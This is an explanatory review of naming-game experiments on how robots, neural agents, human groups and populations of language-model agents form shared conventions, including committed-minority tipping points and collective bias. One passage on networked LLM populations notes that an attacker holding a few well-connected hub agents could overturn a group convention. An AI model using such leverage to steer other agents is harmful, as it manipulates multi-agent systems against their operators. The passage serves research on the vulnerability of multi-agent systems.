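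The experimenter took words such as "slithy", "mimsy" and "vorpal" from Lewis Carroll and decided what each one meant. For each word, an agent saw a few example pictures and averaged their DINOv2 measurements. It then gave a new picture the word whose average was closest to that picture's measurements. With five examples each of frogs, horses and ships, one agent named 98% of new pictures correctly.

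Words were harder to learn when they covered things that looked different. With three words to choose from, accuracy was 94% when the word stood for a single category, 85% when it covered two similar categories, and 53% when it covered two very different ones. *Lexical Consensus* describes the last result as approaching chance, but guessing would have given only 33%.

A second test separated similarity of appearance from similarity of meaning. Agents named pictures correctly 88% of the time when a word covered two categories that looked alike but were unrelated in meaning, and 82% of the time when the categories were related in meaning but looked different.

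The experimenter then gave several agents different examples of the same three words. For each picture, a program accepted a word if at least 70% of the agents chose it. When the agents learnt from these decisions, the group's accepted words were correct for all the test pictures. Without feedback, they were already correct for 98%, which left almost no room for improvement.

These agents only had to agree on which pictures a given word covered, and the experimenter had already decided the right answer. They never faced the central problem of a naming game, because they did not invent words and no two words competed for the same meaning. The program that counted their choices also coordinated the agents, whereas naming games have no coordinator.

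In the November study, fixed-role speakers also received DINOv2 measurements of the faces. Listeners understood them in 89% of games, but the speakers' coherence was only 14%. Shared perception can lead agents to group pictures in similar ways, but it gives them no reason to choose the same arbitrary word for a group.

Agents can invent shared words even when their vision networks are frozen. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a frozen vision network, a private memory and a language model, and had the agents coin words for artificial pictures of alien creatures, rocks and objects. Every population reached 95% consensus, after an average of 16 rounds for two agents with three pictures and 4,572 rounds for twenty agents with ten. The researchers propose the method for robots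 exploring other planets, but they tested it only in simulation, with speaker and hearer looking at the same image.

### What the designers supplied

The four main designs leave different parts of the problem to the agents:

| | Built in | Learned | Access to other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper Naming Game | Object detection, tracking, scoring rules | Views, individuals and names | Words and pointing directions |
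| Grounded colour naming game | Object detection, colour space, learning rules | Colour categories and words | Words and pointing; one robot's readings in the shared condition |
| Neural agents of November 2026 | 100 words, learning rules, vision networks for photographs | What each word covers and when to use it | Words and the outcome of each game |
| *Lexical Consensus* | Vision network, words and their intended meanings | Which pictures fit each word | A central count of the agents' choices |

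None of these agents can inspect another's memory. Many earlier neural models did not keep agents this separate. In some, the training program traced a listener's error back through the message into the speaker's network to calculate how the speaker should change. This gave the speaker a detailed correction based on the inside of the listener's network, which no one could get from a conversation. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* presents its model as the first to train populations of agents that both speak and listen without using either this kind of access or examples of human language.

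But the neural agents have an advantage over the robots, because the speaker and listener receive exactly the same measurements of each object, even though they see the objects in a different order. The two robots that disagreed about the yellow duck may have measured it differently. Training the neural agents on the robots' separate readings would show whether the agents can still agree on words when their measurements of the same object differ.

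## Naming games played by people

The agents in the earlier experiments followed programmed learning rules. Games with human players test whether a group still reaches agreement when its members learn and choose words in their own way.

### One face, many names

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited players on the web and put them in groups of 24, 48 or 96. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face for the whole session. In each round the software paired players, and both partners had 20 seconds to type a name for the face. Each partner earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't, though nobody's balance could fall below zero. The partners then saw each other's answers and moved on to new partners.

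Both partners typed at the same time, so there was no speaker or hearer. Players did not know who their partner was, how many people were in the group or how many of its members they could meet. They earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

The experimenters varied who could meet whom. The table gives the average share of a group that came to use its most popular name:

| Network | Possible partners | Share using the top name |
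|---|---|---|
| Ring | The two nearest players on each side | 30% |
| Random | Four players picked at random | 33% |
| Fully mixed | Everyone | 96% |

Players on a ring quickly found names that worked with their neighbours, and in some groups half the answers matched by the fourth round. Progress then slowed, because neighbouring clusters had settled on different names. Groups on random networks stalled in a similar way. In both kinds of network, no name spread to more than 45% of a group.

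Fully mixed groups did worse at first, since players seldom met the same partner twice and no local favourites could form. But in groups of 24, the leading name passed 60% by round 12, and everyone came to use it between rounds 20 and 22. A single group of 96 agreed in a similar number of rounds, even though its members had proposed 120 different names. One run is too few to test the minimal naming game's prediction that a group four times as large needs about twice as many rounds per player.

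People in the other networks might have agreed eventually, but the groups of 48 played for only about 30 rounds. When Centola and Baronchelli simulated groups of that size, random networks reached consensus within about 180 rounds and rings took more than 1,000.

Centola and Baronchelli also compared each answer with the rules of the minimal naming game. In 95% of cases, the player typed a name that an agent with the same history could have said. This test is lenient because an agent that has heard ten names without a match could say any of them, and because nearly every answer fits once a group has agreed.

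### Names and hashtags

Priniski, Linford and colleagues (2026) publicly registered their hypotheses and planned analysis, then repeated the face game with twelve new groups of 20 or 50 people (*Network structure shapes consensus dynamics through individual decisions*). Fully mixed groups again agreed faster than groups connected in a ring.

Other groups read an account of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster and tried to match hashtags for it. They agreed more slowly, and the type of network made less difference. Priniski and colleagues attribute this to the choice of labels: "Mary" and "Emily" are equally good names for a stranger's face, but "#Earthquake" and "#Nuclear" describe different parts of the story. Players therefore kept trying hashtags of their own. In the last round, only about half repeated their previous answer, compared with 80% in the face game. The 2015 result may therefore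 apply best where the options are interchangeable.

The minimal naming game also reached agreement faster than the human groups in both tasks. Its agents invent a word only when they have none, whereas people kept suggesting new ones after hearing their partners' answers.

### Planted participants

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, used the face game to test whether a committed minority could replace a name that everyone already used. They recruited 194 people for ten fully mixed groups of 20 to 30. A match now earned 10 cents and a mismatch cost 10 cents.

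Each group also contained *confederates*, who worked for the experimenters. According to *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), they usually typed nothing until the other players had settled on a name, with at most two exceptions. All the confederates then began typing the same alternative, such as "Mary", and never changed it. The other players could not tell who the confederates were.

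| Confederates' share of the group | Other players who used the new name |
|---|---|
| Below 25% (the largest was 21%) | 6% on average by the final round |
| 25–27% | 72–100% |
| 31% | 100% |

All five groups with the smaller minorities kept the old name, and all five with the larger minorities switched. If the size of the minority made no difference, all five switches would occur in the groups with larger minorities only once in 252 times. In one matched pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

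The experiment shows that this game has a tipping point, but gives only a rough estimate of where it is. No group had a minority between 21% and 25%, and the experiment included very few groups at each minority size.

### Why 25% and not 10%

In the minimal naming game, a committed minority can replace the established name with its own if it makes up only about 10% of the population. An agent that hears the minority's name once adds it to its inventory and is then as likely to say it as the established name. Centola and colleagues assumed that people are harder to sway. In their model, each person remembers the last twelve names they heard and says the most frequent one, so hearing the minority's name once doesn't change what they say.

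A short calculation shows where this leads. Let *c* be the committed share and *x* the share of all answers that are "Mary". Let *f*(*x*) be the chance that "Mary" makes up most of the twelve names a person remembers, with a coin toss if it makes up exactly half. The committed players always say "Mary" and the others say it with probability *f*(*x*), so the group is in balance when

*x* = *c* + (1 − *c*) *f*(*x*)

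Solving for *c* gives the committed share that would hold "Mary" at a given level:

*c* = (*x* − *f*(*x*)) / (1 − *f*(*x*))

| "Mary" as a share of all answers | Chance that an uncommitted person says it | Committed share needed for balance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 19.1% |
| 25% | 3.4% | 22.3% |
| 32% | 10.3% | 24.2% |
| 40% | 24.7% | 20.4% |

The last column never rises above 24.2%. If 20% of the group is committed, "Mary" levels off at about 21% of all answers. If more than 24.2% is committed, the name spreads until everyone uses it. Centola and colleagues found the same figure by simulating large populations.

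They chose a memory of twelve names using data from earlier face games, so the model predicted the threshold before the new groups played. It also predicted about 80% of individual answers correctly. But memories longer than twelve fitted the earlier data about as well, and the threshold depends on memory length. A memory of four names requires a minority of more than 10%, and a memory of 100 requires 40%. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) also finds that the threshold rises with memory, but more and more slowly.

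The outcome also depends on how long the group plays. The human groups played about 45 rounds on average, and in simulations of that length, minorities of 25 to 30% did not always finish converting the group.

### How far the 25% figure applies

Centola and colleagues write that they do not expect 25% to be a universal value, but the university's press release, Sloane's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, applies it to "any type of movement". The release also reports that doubling and tripling the payments for keeping the old name did not prevent change. The published article and its supplement report testing a preference for one name only in simulated agents. In those simulations, a minority could still win when agents valued the old name twice as much as the new one, and a minority of less than 10% was enough when they valued the new name twice as much.

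Estimates from outside the laboratory vary far more. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), which applies the same design to language models, cites figures from 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes to 40% for gender conventions in company leadership.

Ye, Zino and colleagues (2021), in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, ran a related experiment with 20 groups designed for 12 players. Two, three or four players (17, 25 or 33%) were computer bots that switched to a new option and stuck to it. The bots' option won in 16 groups, but at least one group with 25% bots kept the old one for all 24 rounds. Ye and colleagues then fitted a model to the players' choices. In the model, minorities above 25% succeeded quickly and those below 19% did not succeed within 50,000 rounds. Between 19% and 25%,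 success depended on how many people were willing to try something new early.

Players saw what share of the group had chosen each option and earned a bonus only if everyone agreed, so the experiment did not test local coordination alone. Because the bots never switched, sticking with the old option could not earn the bonus, which may have made these groups easier to tip toward the new one.

People may also punish each other for changing. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups whose preferences gradually moved away from an established norm. A model that compared the benefit of abandoning the norm with the penalty for standing out correctly predicted the outcome in 96% of groups. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms survived. In the face game, the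 only penalty is 10 cents for a mismatch.

### Crabs, bunnies and sumo wrestlers

In the face game, players only had to agree on a name. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) also had players form categories. The researchers created a series of 1,500 shapes, each slightly different from the one before, with no natural boundaries between them.

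In each round of the *Grouping Game*, two players saw the same three shapes in different orders. The speaker typed a label of up to six characters for one of the shapes, and the hearer tried to pick out that shape. Both earned 10 cents if the hearer was right and lost 1 cent if not. Nobody saw the same shape twice, so a player who reused a label was applying it to a category of shapes.

The 1,480 participants all lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. They played in 80 pairs and in groups of 6, 8, 24 and 50 people, with 15 groups of each size. Within a group, any member could play with any other. Each person played at least 100 rounds.

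Guilbeault and colleagues compared the main labels of every pair of groups of the same size. For each pair, they divided the number of labels that both groups used by the number of different labels that either group used. If one group used "crab", "bunny" and "sumo" and the other used "crab", "bunny" and "hat", they would share two labels out of four, or 50%.

| Group size | Average share of labels in common |
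|---|---|
| 2 | 6% |
| 24 | 35% |
| 50 | 50% |

Different pairs also divided the series of shapes in different places. Guilbeault and colleagues found no significant difference between the divisions in the groups of 50, but with only 15 groups, this does not prove the divisions were the same.

The result is surprising because larger groups produced more labels, which might have made them diverge. Guilbeault and colleagues explain it by the tipping point. A few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many people independently, while most of the nearly 5,000 labels occurred to very few. In a large group, only the common labels start with enough supporters to spread.

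Suppose that 40% of people would think of "crab" unprompted and 2% would think of "sumo", and that a label needs support from 25% of a group. In a group of 50, that means 13 people. "Crab" would have that many supporters in about 99% of groups, and "sumo" in almost none. In a pair, however, one person is half the group, so any label that either partner suggests passes the threshold. "Sumo" would pass in only 4% of pairs, but there are thousands of other rare labels, so different pairs can easily end up with different ones.

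Two findings count against the alternative explanation that "crab" won simply because it described the shapes best. First, pairs who tried "crab" or "bunny" often failed to adopt it. Second, Guilbeault and colleagues trained confederates to say "sumo" for the shapes that people usually called "crab", and "sumo" won in all six groups of 24. The confederates made up 37% of each group, well above 25%, so the test shows that enough confederates can overcome a label's appeal, but not where the threshold lies.

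The six groups also shared 58% of their labels, compared with 35% for ordinary groups of that size. Some of this similarity came from the confederates, who brought the same labels to every group.

Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that the same process could help explain why separate societies often have similar categories. Their groups never met, but they were not as independent as distant societies are, because all the players had grown up with English words and knew what crabs and bunnies look like. Large groups filtered out individual quirks, which made these shared associations visible. If groups started with different associations, their categories might converge within each culture but still differ between cultures. Repeating the game with speakers of unrelated languages would test this.

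### Existing words, pay and short sessions

Unlike Steels's agents, the players in all these experiments already had a language. Centola and Baronchelli considered whether some names were familiar enough to have an advantage from the start. They ran two more groups in which players chose from ten popular girls' names, listed in a different order for each player, and the results were the same. In the other groups, players typed more different names than there were people, so no single name was an obvious choice, but the players still knew which words were names. The face game shows how a group selects a convention from existing words, but it provides little evidence about how the first words arose.

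In other experiments, people could not use words. *The Emergence of Consensus* describes one by Bruno Galantucci in which two people had to meet in the same virtual room and could communicate only through a device that made writing impossible, so they developed their own signs. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, gave pairs of people a colour-matching game that other researchers had first used with baboons. The pairs settled on arbitrary rankings of the colours, which they used to choose the same colour from any two. When experienced players got new partners, they formed a convention faster, but it was not the one they had used before. People can thus form conventions without words, although these experiments involved only pairs.

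Payment is a smaller problem for the main claim. Centola and Baronchelli point out that they rewarded players for matching one partner, never for agreeing as a group, so group-wide agreement was a by-product. In Priniski and colleagues' replication, players earned points for matches and only the top scorer received a $10 bonus, yet fully mixed groups still converged on a name. But the rewards gave everyone the same goal and no reason to prefer one name over another. *Synchronising institutions and value systems* describes a model of opinions in which local coordination alone did not produce agreement, and warns against generalising between conventions as different as drawings, words and opinions.

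The short sessions are a harder limitation to overcome. Centola and Baronchelli could not keep more than about 100 people playing together for long, so they used the minimal naming game to predict what larger groups would do over longer periods. Priniski and colleagues found that the agents in this model reach agreement faster than people do, which makes those predictions less reliable, especially the estimates of how many rounds a large human group would need.

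## Naming games played by language models

A large language model is a program trained to continue text. Because it can follow written instructions, it can play much the same game that people played in the face experiments. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play such a game. The agents in each group were copies of one model and differed only in the games they remembered.

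### Twenty-four copies of one model

For each game, the program drew two agents at random and sent each a prompt. The prompt described a partnership game in which "Player 1" and "Player 2" each pick a name from a list of ten letters at the same time. Both players gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. The prompt gave Player 1 the goal of maximising its own points and listed the agent's last five games, with both players' choices and the points. The agent answered with a letter and then a reason.

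The prompt misleadingly described 100 rounds with a single partner, although the partner could change with every game. It never mentioned a group, and agents earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed. The program shuffled the list of letters for every agent in every game, so no letter had the advantage of always coming first.

The experiment used Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Flint Ashery and colleagues quizzed the models on the rules and on their own past games. Scores for each kind of question were nearly always above 80%, though Llama 2 was poor at counting its earlier choices.

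Groups of all four models came to agree on a letter, and all but Llama 2 had done so by round 15. If a round has as many games as the group has agents, as in the researchers' later work, each agent had played about 30 games by then. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters. The larger groups needed about as many rounds as the smaller ones. In the minimal naming game, each agent has to play more games when the group is larger, but larger groups also invent more names in that game, whereas the language models chose from a list that stayed the same length.

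### An even start and a one-sided finish

When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked "A" in their first game and their groups settled on it, so an individual preference carried over to the group. To study what happens when agents have no such preference, the researchers gave them just two letters, Q and M, recorded thousands of first choices by agents with empty memories, and then ran 40 groups of each model.

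| Model | First choices for M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the result *collective bias*, meaning that a group settles on one option more often than its members' separate first choices would suggest.

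The evidence of bias is strong for the Llama models but weak for Claude, since a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The bias also depends on the names. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24, which could easily be due to chance.

Llama 3.1's early choices show where the bias comes from. In its second game, an agent almost always repeated a letter that had just worked and switched to its partner's letter after a mismatch. Neither habit favors Q or M, and overall, 48.7% of agents chose M.

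By the third game, an agent can draw on two earlier games. Eight histories are about equally likely, and they form four pairs, with the two histories in each pair differing only in that Q and M are swapped. In the table, "Q–M" means that the agent chose Q and its partner chose M.

| History | Chooses M | Same history, letters exchanged | Chooses M | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M–M, then M–M | 99.9% | Q–Q, then Q–Q | 1.1% | 50.5% |
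| Q–M, then M–M | 100% | M–Q, then Q–Q | 0.4% | 50.2% |
| Q–Q, then Q–M | 93.6% | M–M, then M–Q | 15.9% | 54.8% |
| M–Q, then Q–M | 84.8% | Q–M, then M–Q | 54.9% | 69.9% |

An agent that treated the letters alike would average 50% in every row. The first two rows are close to that, but the last row, for agents that have failed twice, is not. An agent that tried M and then Q goes back to M 85% of the time, while one that tried Q and then M goes back to Q only 45% of the time. Over all eight histories, agents choose M 56.3% of the time.

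M takes the early lead in every run. Chance alone would also give one letter an early lead, but that letter would be Q as often as M. M's lead grows because agents who see M more often build up histories that make them choose it again.

The bias does not seem to come from the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant. The researchers repeated the test on a version of Llama 3.1 without that training, using two random strings of characters as names. The agents chose one of the strings 50.6% of the time in their first game and 63% of the time in their second.

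### Overturning an established letter

The researchers also started groups in full agreement on one letter and added a committed minority that always chose the other.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

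The letter that usually won from an even start was also harder to replace. Llama 3.1 agents whose memories held only successful games with Q switched to M without any committed agents. Claude groups needed the same number of committed agents to switch in either direction, which is another reason to doubt that they favoured either letter. The share they needed, 21%, is close to the 25% found in groups of people.

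Comparisons between the models are approximate because Llama 3 agents remembered three games instead of five, and because the researchers gave the other models 30 rounds to switch.

### Had the models read about the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. The first is that the program makes agreement trivial, because after a match it cuts each agent's list of words down to the matching word.

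Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend this deletion rule as a standard part of the naming game. But their original article describes deletion only in the theoretical model it uses for comparison, while the language-model agents see the full list of names every time. The results fit this description, since Llama 3.1 agents that remembered only the name Q could still choose M.

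The second, more serious objection is that language models have probably been trained on the scientific literature on coordination games, so they may be reproducing its findings. Barrie and Törnberg tested this by showing the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asking whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a choice that had worked. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge on one choice.

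The reply points out that the models' answers described a different game, with two players instead of a population. In the example that Barrie and Törnberg quote, GPT-4.1 predicted that two players would find a match and stick to it. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they faced one player or a population, every answer was one player. In a population, sticking with the first successful name would hinder agreement, because different pairs start with different names.

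Llama 3.1's behavior in the two-letter game supports this point. After a mismatch, the two players swap letters, and after a match, neither changes. If agents followed only these rules, a group with twelve agents on each letter would stay split forever. The agreement that Llama 3.1 groups reach must therefore depend largely on how agents respond to longer histories, which Barrie and Törnberg's questions did not cover.

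The reply also cites the results with committed minorities, arguing that agents following a memorised script would not give up an established name. Giving it up shows that the agents respond to their partners, but they could have learnt that habit from text too. Collective bias is better evidence, because Llama 3.1 could not have learnt from earlier experiments that its groups settle on M, and the models differ in how strongly they favour it.

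Barrie and Törnberg give good reason to think that the models already knew how to coordinate with a partner, so the experiment does not show agents discovering coordination for themselves. The reply shows, however, that this knowledge does not determine which name a group will choose or how firmly it will keep it. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that prior knowledge can also affect experiments with people, since economics students reach the textbook outcome of coordination games more often than others do.

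### Agreement before any negotiation

In a later experiment, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game with twelve smaller models that anyone can download. The game again had 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five games. Ten of the models formed conventions in at least 90% of their runs.

Six of them did so within 50 games, the earliest point at which the program could detect a convention. Complete records survive for five of the six, and in these the agents matched on the first name in the list in all of the first 20 games. The agents had nothing to negotiate because they were copies of the same model, saw the same list, and all made the same first choice.

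Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list, as Flint Ashery and colleagues had done from the start. The same five models now took 75 to 129 games to agree. They still settled on the same name as before, so they must have shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its position. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before.

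Bin Tareaf's simulation of the minimal naming game took a median of 2,076 games, so the language models were 2 to 28 times faster. That median looks high, because the minimal game takes about 1.3 million games with 10,000 agents, which the usual *N*¹·⁵ rule scales down to only about 150 games for 24 agents. The rule is rough for such small groups, but Flint Ashery and colleagues also found that the minimal game closely tracked their language models at this size. The speed advantage may therefore come mostly from how Bin Tareaf set up the comparison.

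Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised the experiments. Their answers did not predict how they behaved in the naming game or any of the four other games he tested. This weakens the case for treating recognition as evidence of recall.

Small changes to the prompt strongly affected whether groups formed a convention. Each agent's prompt included a short description of its character. When Bin Tareaf laid out this description as a table instead of a sentence, the share of Phi-3 groups that formed a convention fell from 90% to zero. Groups using Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model related to the one in the earlier experiment, never formed a convention until he described the agents as self-interested, after which they always did.

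The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention also varied by model. Two models switched when 20% of agents were committed to an alternative, and five needed 30 or 40%. Two others kept their convention even at 40%.

### Larger groups are more predictable

Running a language model for every choice is too slow for very large groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found a way round this. With two words, each remembered game has four possible combinations of choices, so an agent that remembers up to five games can have only

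1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

different memories. The researchers presented each of these to a model once and recorded the scores it gave to the two words, *w*₁ and *w*₂. The probability of choosing the first word is then

*P*₁ = e^(*w*₁/*T*) / (e^(*w*₁/*T*) + e^(*w*₂/*T*))

where *T* is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At their setting of 0.5, a word that scores one point higher than the other has an 88% chance. Simulated agents looked up these probabilities instead of consulting the model, and their groups behaved much like groups of real language models.

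The study tested Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, on eleven pairs of words such as "she" and "he" or "old" and "young". In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen the agents' initial preference, reverse it, or create one where they had none. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Results also varied by model. Given "her" and "his", Phi-4 and QwQ groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences.

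The word pairs come from a test for social stereotypes, but the results do not measure prejudice. According to City St George's, the lead researcher's university, "bias" here means a mismatch between what agents prefer individually and what their group settles on, not a departure by the group from human values.

The favoured word won more often in larger groups, and above a certain size it won every time the group reached agreement. That size was two agents when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 when QwQ chose between "Black" and "White".

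Group size matters partly because chance can outweigh a small bias in a small group but averages out in a large one. If 24 agents each chose M with the 56.3% probability from the earlier example, M would lead in about two thirds of groups and Q in about a fifth, with the rest tied. In groups of 1,000, Q would lead less than once in 10,000 times. The bias also acts again in later games, which is how groups of only 24 Llama 3.1 agents could choose M in all 40 runs.

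For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after playing with an agent in state *j*. Then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term counts agents leaving state *k*, and the second counts agents entering it. Full agreement on either word is an equilibrium of this equation, but it may be unstable. For some models and word pairs, a group that had agreed on the less favoured word would abandon it after a slight disturbance. For others, agreement on either word would last, but a large group starting with empty memories always settles on the same word.

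Large Llama groups failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". For "less" and "more", the equation shows that agreement on either word is unstable, so the group keeps using both.

### Networks of language models

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) put the same simulated agents on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Most groups took longer to agree when each agent had few partners. With four partners each, QwQ groups took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as fully mixed ones, depending on the word pair. With 16 partners, they took at most 1.8 times as long. Llama groups were less consistent, and for three word pairs they agreed fastest on the sparse networks.

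The network seldom changed which word won. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 had the same usual winner on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When everyone could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of groups of 1,000 and in all larger groups. But when each agent had four partners, "he" won in 71% of groups of 1,000 and in every group of 100,000. The reversal became more reliable as groups grew, so chance variation in small groups does not explain it.

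Network structure mattered more for committed minorities. On the most uneven network, about half the agents had four or five partners, while a few hubs had up to 100. The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depended heavily on where the experimenters placed them. The last column gives the estimated share of places in all games that those agents filled, assuming every link was equally likely to be used.

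| Position of committed agents | Median share of agents needed | Estimated share of places in games |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 18% |
| Random agents | 16% | 16% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 17% |

The three thresholds differ widely as shares of the population but are nearly the same as shares of the games. This agrees with Mistry and colleagues' finding that a tiny committed minority could win the minimal naming game if it did much of the talking. An attacker who controls a few hubs could therefore change a convention that would withstand the same number of agents placed at random. Passaro and colleagues also found that, for most of the models, conventions were easier to overturn in networked groups than in fully mixed ones.

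### Letting the model decide what counts as a match

In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used a language model in the minimal naming game only to decide whether the hearer accepted the speaker's word. The program chose the word and updated the agents' lists as usual, counting a "yes" from the model as a success and a "no" as a failure.

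This allows two kinds of error. A hearer can reject a word it already has, so that a deserved success does not count. Or it can accept a word it has never held and throw away its whole list. Let π be the probability that it accepts a word on its list, and φ the probability that it accepts one that is not. The ordinary game has π = 1 and φ = 0. De Nobili and colleagues calculated that agreement is stable when

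3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

If φ is zero, π must be greater than 1/3, the same threshold as in the earlier model whose agents sometimes failed to delete words.

The three models tested made different errors. Mistral 7B behaved almost as in the ordinary game at every temperature. Llama 3.1 8B accepted too many unfamiliar words at high temperatures. At the highest temperature, π settled at about 0.55 while φ started at about 0.50, which makes the expression negative. As the group became more orderly, φ fell and agreement became possible.

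Phi-3 14B fits the condition less well. At the lowest temperature, π was about 0.75 and φ was near zero, which easily satisfies the condition, but the group had not agreed after 175,000 games. At the highest temperature, π was about 0.30 and φ about 0.04, which makes the expression −0.18, yet agents had only about one word each within 10,000 games. De Nobili and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the agents' word lists. Low-temperature agents accumulated up to 34 words each, and high-temperature agents fewer than four. The condition describes whether agreement between two words is stable, so it cannot predict how long a group takes to discard dozens of words.

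The wording of the question is a bigger problem. The prompt listed the hearer's words and asked, "Do we add w to the list?", where w was the new word. But the program added the word after a "no" and cleared the list after a "yes". The error rates may therefore reflect how each model responded to a confusing question more than how well it recognised words. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that other wordings could change the rates, but they did not test any.

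### When the result is always the same

Anagnou and Salge argue that a word is not a convention if a large group of identical agents always settles on it. They accept the original ten-letter experiment as an example of a norm, because agents reward and penalise each other through points and different runs can end with different letters. But they consider it a weak example because of the strong collective bias.

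Above the size at which the outcome becomes fixed, the word fails their test. They call it *social scaffolding*, meaning behaviour that a group maintains through interaction but could not have settled differently under similar conditions. It doesn't matter to them whether agreement on the other word would also last, because the group never reaches that agreement.

Lewis's definition leads to a different answer. His fifth clause requires only that people would also be content to follow some alternative if nearly everyone else did, not that the group could have arrived at that alternative by itself. The payoffs meet this condition because a lone agent loses points by departing from either word. A large group's word is therefore still a convention when agreement on the other word would last. The case is harder when agents abandon the other word even after everyone has adopted it, as Llama 3.1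 agents did with Q, because their choices did not follow the payoffs.

Anagnou and Salge's criterion also depends on which conditions count as similar. Large groups choosing between "her" and "his" can reach only one outcome if every run must use the same model, but two if the model may vary, and the rules of the game favour neither. GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he" even depends on which agents can meet each other.

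The same question applies to human conventions. In Guilbeault and colleagues' shape-naming game, larger groups were more likely than smaller ones to settle on the same labels as each other, such as "crab". If even larger groups always chose "crab", the label would fail Anagnou and Salge's test, even though other words would have worked and a large enough committed minority could still replace it.

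Their other criticism applies to groups of every size. The prompt told the agents to maximise their points, which they earned by matching, so the experiments show that language models can maintain a shared rule when given a reason to, but not which rules they would develop without a specified score. Anagnou and Salge propose studying agents with vaguer instructions, such as a purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" that is also inclined to help the seller's agent.
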